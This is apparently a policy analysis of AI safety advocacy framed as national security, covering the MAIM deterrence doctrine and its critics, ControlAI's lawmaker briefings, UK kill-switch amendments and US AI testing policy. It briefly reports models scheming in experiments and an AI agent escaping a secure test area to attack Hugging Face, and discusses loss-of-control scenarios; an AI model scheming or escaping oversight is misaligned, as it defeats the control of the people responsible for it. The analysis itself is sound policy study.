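Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that states will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before anyone gains an irreversible lead, and he lists this among the dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases its plan on the same incentive. Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers.

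In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues first reject three alternatives to their own plan. They argue that leaving developers alone would put dangerous models in the hands of terrorists, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the pause. An American Manhattan Project for AI would be visible from space and would need many Chinese researchers. They see no reason why Beijing would do nothing, and they expect such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

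Superintelligence Strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant for rival superpowers, and nonproliferation for terrorists and small rogue states, which threats may not restrain. The paper proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines how capable a model is and chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that can be counted. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad. The paper argues that China might cooperate for the same reason that the United States paid to secure loose nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

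Nonproliferation also covers the models. Governments would run mandatory tests of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping amateurs build weapons. Developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their system to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up.

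The competitiveness part of Superintelligence Strategy covers most of what a hawk would ask for anyway, including drones, AI in military command, and chip factories outside Taiwan. It also includes easier immigration for AI scientists and legal duties for AI agents, such as a duty not to lie. Some of these measures have little to do with preventing a catastrophe, but they make it easier to present the whole strategy as a plan for national strength.

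### How MAIM is meant to work

The deterrence part of Superintelligence Strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. The paper's greatest concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. It describes 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper calls losing control "highly likely and the default" if anyone tries this at full speed.

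A rival such as China has reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails, because the Americans could use a system they control to dominate China, and a system they lose control of would threaten China too. MAIM thus lets security agencies treat loss of control as a problem of deterrence between states, since a state can deter another from risking the creation of an uncontrolled AI system even though nobody can deter the system itself once it escapes.

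Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage. Agencies read a developer's internal messages and break into employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders steal the model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often. Training runs go wrong for innocent reasons too, so the victim may not notice.
3. Open cyberattack. The attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power supply and accepts that the victim will know.
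4. Physical attack on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The authors think that this is probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including strikes on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this situation already exists, because today's projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage the construction. But the paper also calls on governments to keep the stand-off stable by telling rivals what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The last proposal is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. The paper also suggests that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code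 and report only whether it complied.

Superintelligence Strategy says that it does not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities but analyses a situation, as Cold War strategists did. However, the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Hendrycks as wanting to build up the capacity to hack data centres "as a deterrent". These statements are compatible, since a state can build a weapon in the hope of never using it, but Hendrycks is still advising preparation for such attacks.

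Some simple arithmetic shows how much this kind of deterrence demands. The formula and the numbers are purely illustrative, and neither the authors nor their critics use them. Let *p* be the chance that rivals detect a project and stop it, *B* the gain to the racing state if it succeeds, and *L* the loss to that state if rivals sabotage it. Racing is a bad bet, and deterrence holds, when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

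Suppose that *B* is 100 and *L* is 50. If *p* is 0.6, the expected loss is 30 and the expected gain is 40, so the state races. If *p* is 0.7, the loss is 35 and the gain is 30, and it holds back. The turning point is a two in three chance of getting caught and stopped.

A gain of 100 may be far too low, since *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as something close to control of the world. With *B* at 1,000 and *L* still at 50, rivals would have to stop the project more than 95 percent of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, raises this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), arguing that a threat that only delays a project may not deter a state that sees its survival at stake. Rivals could raise *L* by threatening targets beyond the project, and if *L* also reached 1,000, stopping the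 project half the time would be enough. But they would then be relying on the top of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

### The critics and the replies

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published within days of the strategy, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or is sabotaged, so *L*, measured against stopping voluntarily, would be close to zero, and hardly any value of *p* would be high enough. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threats are useful even against a determined rival, because it would have to divert money from research to protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats could slow a race,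 but *Superintelligence Strategy* had presented them as a way to deter one.

Detection is the next difficulty. The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), on the AI Frontiers website that Hendrycks edits, argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits. MIRI notes that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so a foreign government has even less chance. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use threats of sabotage to win inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

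Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most laboratories is lax, that spying on rivals' technology is already an intelligence agency's job, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Deterrence could begin with what spies can see now and develop into formal inspection. This avoids the circularity as long as the laboratories stay easy to penetrate, but the problem would return if they tightened security as Aschenbrenner advises.

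Critics also ask what exactly would trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI adds that by the time AI systems were doing all the research, it might be too late to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is a usable red line and that, in most projections, it would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They also defend some vagueness by pointing out that American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and that no rival has tested them. This comparison is only partly convincing, because everybody notices a blackout, whereas a laboratory can hand over its research to AI a few percent at a time.

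An attack could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. The RAND commentators called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is coercive and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But leaders on both sides would need to change their minds before the first attack, because a president who still saw a data centre as an ordinary business might well treat a strike on one as an act of war.

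Finally, sabotage requires a target that attackers can find and damage. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it, and that they could rebuild whatever they lost. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them down but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and depends on fragile supply chains. A commenter defending the strategy below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable, but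 accepted that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

Much of this dispute comes from MAIM's name, which echoes mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that launched its missiles could expect to be destroyed in return, whereas a state using MAIM attacks first, before its rival has finished its project. Hendrycks and Khoja now call the parallel with nuclear deterrence "pedagogical" and prefer to compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers critics who complain that MAIM lacks a guaranteed second strike. But the new comparison is much less reassuring, because the campaign against Iran has included actual sabotage, while neither superpower attacked the other during the nuclear stand-off.

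Some of the critics at RAND have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of a doctrine that depends on it remaining easy to sabotage. MIRI accepts the threat of force but would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor that more easily, but it would delay many of AI's benefits.

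### What each asks of a government

A government could not follow both doctrines at once. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories secure enough to keep out Chinese intelligence, with extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers. Hendrycks and his colleagues would protect them only against well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders. They say stricter security would alarm Beijing, could take years, and could drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also want the United States and China to leave their data centres exposed to attack, while Aschenbrenner wants to defend them. Aschenbrenner would bargain with China after winning, whereas Hendrycks and his colleagues would start now by discussing what each side would not tolerate.

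In Aschenbrenner's plan, the winner can use its lead to work on safety, but it will be under great pressure to keep going. He openly acknowledges this risk and offers little protection against it beyond competent leadership. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on fear of sabotage rather than the leader's restraint. They expect that fear to hold back both superpowers, including the United States, until conditions allow a slow recursion under international supervision. As a standard for acceptable risk, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

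For someone whose main concern is loss of control, *Superintelligence Strategy* is the better doctrine in theory, because it tries to prevent the most dangerous step rather than have the United States take it first. But it is much harder to persuade politicians, its intended readers, to adopt it. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat of Chinese sabotage as weak and giving in to blackmail. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership", although its central idea requires the United States not to try to lead by too much.

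## Does the security frame persuade?

Evidence that security language changes minds is different from evidence that it changes policy. A politician can come to believe that superintelligence threatens the country without voting for anything, and a government can tighten its controls on AI for reasons that no advocate suggested. One of the more detailed records of an attempt to change minds comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Since December 2024 it has briefed lawmakers, first in Britain and later in the United States, Canada and Germany. It tells them directly that AI could cause human extinction and asks them to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

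### ControlAI's briefings

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez first looked for people already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to strangers and following up persistently.

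Two ControlAI staff usually attend each 45-minute briefing. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for basic tasks. One staffer told her that it was "only good for chicken recipes". She introduces the claim that AI could cause extinction by showing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of people who signed it. If she opened with the claim alone, they would ask how, and an unknown advocate has little authority to answer.

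She then explains that engineers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they don't fully understand how the systems work. She describes experiments in which models schemed, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to prove them safe before anyone uses them. Finally, she asks the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

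Security plays a small part in this pitch. García Martínez quotes a British minister's warning about loss of control, delivered at the Munich Security Conference, but most of her material concerns expert authority, public opinion and product safety. The security wording is in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which lawmakers sign. The statement starts with the experts' warning about extinction and adds that specialised AI is good for growth and public services. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should deliver the binding regulation it promised. A Labour MP might sign mainly because of the promise, and a Conservative because of the security sentence. Since ControlAI used the same text for everybody in Britain, its figures can't show which sentence persuaded lawmakers to sign.

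ControlAI's results are better evidence of how politicians respond to warnings of extinction than of whether the security frame persuades. ControlAI had heard at the outset that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement, yet about one in three of those it met in the first period did. By early 2026 it had more than 110 British supporters, and Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported that about one in two of the lawmakers it briefed went on to sign. Advocates who talk only about China because they think politicians will laugh at extinction may be too pessimistic, at least about British politicians.

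There is less evidence from the United States, where the security frame has its main audience. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It describes superintelligence to them as a global and national security risk and asks for a prohibition that would also bind "foreign adversaries like China". The number of briefings does not show how many people changed their minds. The evidence from Canada has the same limit. ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* uses stronger security language than the British one. It says that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" and calls for a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase Ronald Reagan used in arms control talks. One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, but without a signing rate, the effects of the two wordings cannot be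 compared.

### What a signature is worth

The fullest assessment of the British campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that lgonza co-wrote. It reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months' work by about three full-time staff, and recommends giving ControlAI more money. The post is not independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also provided data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The post discloses all of this and gives enough figures for readers to check some of its conclusions.

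They report more than 160 meetings, with a success rate of about 48.5 percent among politicians who did not already support the campaign, and credit constituents' emails with only five to ten signatures. If each meeting was with a different politician of this kind, the briefings produced about 78 signatures. Nearly 50 of the 125 signatories must then have signed by email or before their meeting had properly begun. Some of them may have agreed with ControlAI all along, as seems possible for Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Their signatures help the campaign but are weak evidence of persuasion.

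The success rate also rose. If a third of the first 70 people signed, and nearly half of all 160, about 60 percent of the other 90 did. García Martínez kept revising her pitch, which may have helped, and a backbencher takes less risk by joining a hundred colleagues than by joining ten. Some of the people she met early may also have signed months later.

The one in two figure covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and most parliamentarians never had one. According to Andrea, ControlAI started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. The 125 signatories made up 8.9 percent of British parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, so 160 meetings reached at most about 11 percent of them. A politician who gives 45 minutes to an unknown nonprofit is probably more curious or worried about AI than one who ignores the email.

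lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other campaigns and place it at or near the top for speed. However, they count peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs, although the government depends on the Commons for its majority. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. Counting MPs alone gives a different picture:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | What they signed |
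|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | A statement calling for binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 | A call for a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

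On this count ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. But it started with a harder task, because few MPs had ever thought about superintelligence, whereas polls already showed 61 percent of the public in favour of a referendum before the People's Pledge began. Signing a parliamentary motion also commits an MP to very little, although the Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

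Supporters of the security frame don't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the parliamentary campaign. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails. But she also asked for "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities" and worried that Britain was being left behind. A minister could meet the request for investment by paying for more data centres, without recognising the threat or adopting guardrails.

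A more demanding request in September 2026 gives some idea of how firm the support was. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime, with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Sobel told Parliament that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", which makes an escaped AI system sound like a hostile state.

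Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. If they had all already signed ControlAI's general statement, about three quarters of its Westminster signatories were willing to go further and support a criminal ban. That is a respectable share, but the government still said a ban was not the right approach, and bills of this type rarely become law without its support.

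It is hard to say how many of these politicians would have spoken up anyway. In one case the connection is visible: Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But nobody has compared the lawmakers ControlAI briefed with similar ones it did not. ControlAI could easily have arranged this by contacting a random half of Parliament first and checking after six months whether that half had asked more questions about superintelligence than the other.

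### The shutdown amendment

In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had helped to cause this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and an operator on whom the government had used force could go to the High Court.

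Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored the amendment, a broad range for such a small group. Superintelligence appears only at the end of the amendment, in a list of possible causes that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. This counts as official recognition of a security threat, but the duty attached to it is only to report on the threat.

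The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June (Hansard, 2026). Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, argued for it almost entirely in security terms. She cited the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in software, called keeping citizens safe the government's "No. 1 duty", and described a kill switch as a form of national sovereignty. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted the security framing and did not dispute the danger, but he used the same framing to turn down the request. He said the bill already let the government give orders to regulated companies when a compromised network threatened national security, and that it could tell one to stop using an AI model and isolate it.

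The House never voted on Sobel's amendment. It did vote on a Conservative proposal that would appeal much more to security hawks, a register of foreign powers that threaten British networks, and rejected it by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A government with a majority can resist both kinds of security argument. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the shutdown idea came up again in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers.

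### Events that need no framing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sobel cited the incident in PoliticsHome to argue for his amendment. But the amendment as drafted covers AI systems available to many people in Britain or to its essential services, so it might not have applied to an agent still in testing.

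American politicians reacted within days. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. ControlAI supported the bill but can hardly take credit for persuading Lieu. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

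Two months earlier, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had written to senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI and competition with China. His office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) shows that he had Mythos in mind. A model that can break into computers already looks like a security problem, so an advocate doesn't need to present it as one. Years of briefings may have taught some politicians how to interpret such news. But the news and the advocates' wording reached politicians in the same months, so the news alone could explain much of the support that advocates credit to their wording.

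### What polls and experiments can measure

To find out whether the wording matters, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive different messages at the same time, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. An ordinary poll lacks this comparison. ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 79 percent of Britons supported a national AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The polling did not measure the effect of security wording, but it does show that such wording could add at most 13 points to support for the safety requirement. If the frame helps with the public, it is more likely to do so by making people care more about a rule they already favour.

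Message tests also need more people than campaigners tend to expect. A common rule of thumb for the number of people required per message is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the share who support the policy and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With support at 50 percent and a difference of five points, *n* is about 1,600. Comparing two messages among Republicans alone would take about 3,200 Republicans. A typical poll of 1,000 adults, with perhaps 350 Republicans in it, could miss a useful effect or report a lucky one.

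Climate campaigners tried security language long before AI safety advocates did, and researchers have tested its effect in an experiment. In *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions About Climate Change* (2012), Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, to public health or to national security. All three articles described the benefits of acting. The researchers had already sorted the participants into six groups by their views on climate change, from alarmed to dismissive.

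The health article was the most likely to make people feel hopeful, across the groups. The security article may have backfired by angering people who doubted or dismissed climate change, the same people advocates of security language had most hoped to reach.

This result is a fairly weak warning for AI safety advocates. With three articles and six groups, each combination had only about 63 people on average, and the researchers were cautious about the backlash. They measured how people felt after reading one article, not whether they supported a law. Their doubtful participants had heard about climate change for years and knew which party cared about it. Most of the people García Martínez was talking to had no settled opinion on AI and had less reason to suspect a trick.

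Climate change also endangers a country's security indirectly, for example by worsening droughts that lead to conflict. Misuse of AI is plainly a security matter, so a security frame may work better for it. Loss of control is closer to climate change in this respect. Any backlash would probably grow if AI safety became as partisan as climate change was in 2010.

### Committee chairs and officials

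Even a large and careful experiment on voters would leave out the people the security frame is mainly aimed at. After the advocate has left, a committee chair hears from party leaders, lobbyists and rival committees, and has to decide which issues to use their influence on. In a small example from the June debate in the Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wanted the cyber security bill to cover more companies and more of the risks from foreign technology. She did not push her amendments to a vote, and instead asked for an assurance that the minister would work with her committee, which he gave. Nothing suggests that she had become less worried about the threat, so a survey of her opinions before and after the debate would have missed her decision.

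Officials are even harder to study. There are few of them, they seldom answer surveys, and much of what persuades them may be classified. They also hear far more from industry than from advocates. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, had 314 meetings with industry or its allies and none with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, but that focus also means the signing rates are for people who mostly don't make the decisions.

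## Policies and institutions won in security language

Between 2022 and 2026, the American and British governments took seven steps that matched or came close to what AI safety advocates had wanted, and justified each at least partly on national security grounds. This count is generous because it may include steps that the advocates did not influence. A step is worth more to advocates if they helped bring it about, if it bound the companies that build AI, and if it lasted. Chip export controls come closest to meeting all three conditions, though hawks wanted them independently of the advocates.

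### Biden's order and memorandum

Advocates' first clear gain was the reporting requirement in Biden's October 2023 executive order. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had needed by then, had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and how the model had done in safety tests. The order imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Advocates' part in the order is unusually well documented because RAND staff helped to draft it. The requirement covered only reporting, so a company could still release a model it had reported as dangerous.

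Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *White House Unveils Executive Order Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a further order on 23 January 2025 revoked what agencies had done to implement Biden's AI orders. A proposed Commerce Department rule that would have made the reports quarterly never took effect. The defence statute had made the reporting duty enforceable, but it could not stop a president who disliked the rest of the order from revoking it. Supporters of the security frame can fairly argue that Biden had put a security power inside an order about safety, equity and workers' rights, so Republicans never had to vote or rule on it as a security policy.

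Biden addressed his National Security Memorandum of October 2024 to agencies, so it placed no duty on companies. In it, he made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. He also told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, to develop classified tests of how well models could hack. Advocates' influence is harder to trace here, although Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI at the time.

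Parts of this arrangement reappeared under Trump. NIST (2025) called the renamed institute "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing commercial AI, which is close to the memorandum's wording. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA the leading role in classified tests of hacking ability. Officials may have arrived at the same arrangement independently. Still, a division of work among agencies seems to survive a change of party more easily than a duty on companies that is closely associated with the previous president.

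### Chip export controls

The Commerce Department first barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and tightened the rules a year later. Unlike voluntary testing agreements, these controls are backed by criminal penalties. Prosecutors have indicted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

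Hawks support chip export controls to hold China back, while safety advocates support them to limit how many actors have dangerous capabilities. Advocates also want governments to know where the chips are, because any future treaty limiting AI would depend on that knowledge. The two groups can cooperate for years without agreeing on which reason matters more.

The difference matters when a president decides that selling chips serves American dominance better than withholding them. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department tightened controls by issuing guidance that exporters need licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Transformer noted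 that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were reportedly trying to get H200s through brokers and rented computing power.

Advocates deserve some credit for the design of the chip controls, since Buchanan, who helped shape them, came from a research centre funded by a safety-minded foundation. But hawks would almost certainly have restricted chips without the advocates' help, and the advocates' support for the controls did not stop Trump when he wanted to sell chips.

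### Two institutes without "safety" in their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Both institutes still exist under other names.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In July the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The Center for AI Policy had feared that a new name would bring a narrower mission. The mission now excludes bias, but so far it still covers loss of control. The institute began without legal power to demand models from developers, so its tests depend on the companies' cooperation.

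The American AI safety institute could have been abolished, as some Republicans wanted after the 2024 election. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which is roughly how a critic would describe the advocates' strategy. Yet he kept the office open to make sure that commercial AI remained secure. A week earlier, he had said that companies wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI would work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on tests and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

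Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safety rules, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In its statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group credited lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Industry had a clear reason to support CAISI, since official test results are useful to developers if they carry no risk of an official refusal. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed such an arrangement, in which CAISI would run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models but have no power to "approve or block deployments". Because companies also supported CAISI, it is hard to say how much advocates contributed to its survival.

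CAISI did more testing than many expected. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers had expected CAISI to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but that it published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek and asked for advice on deploying AI agents securely. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after release, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On paper, these agreements gave the government access to models from most of the leading American developers.

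That spring, officials reportedly pushed out CAISI's new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

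By the autumn CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found that the centre had no permanent head, was not publishing, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared political interference with its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

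CAISI depends on a secretary's goodwill and could disappear without it, so some members of Congress want to establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this. A House committee approved the bill in June 2026. A much larger draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensing outside auditors for frontier developers. Advocates split over that draft because it would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years.

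### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. It withheld the model from the public and shared it with 50 organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Officials who had spent a year removing constraints on AI companies were now trying to influence who Anthropic could supply.

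The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's defence against hacking, held two meetings with companies and trade groups in late April. Officials discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described the administration as reconsidering its "hard line" against safety measures in "a post-Mythos world".

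An executive order was nearly ready in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to see Trump sign it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump pulled it at the last minute and signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed the government 90 days to review a model. The final text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. The system works like this:

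1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
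4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order requires agencies to protect their own networks and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it does not bind developers. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

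Even so, people who opposed the order thought advocates had gained something. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called it a mistake and "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the government. He thought officials were building the machinery for licensing and that classifying the details was "egregious". His assessment of who won is more credible than an advocate's, since he had no reason to exaggerate their success. But Transformer, which is much friendlier to AI safety, wrote in the same issue that federal action had "thus far yielded no wins".

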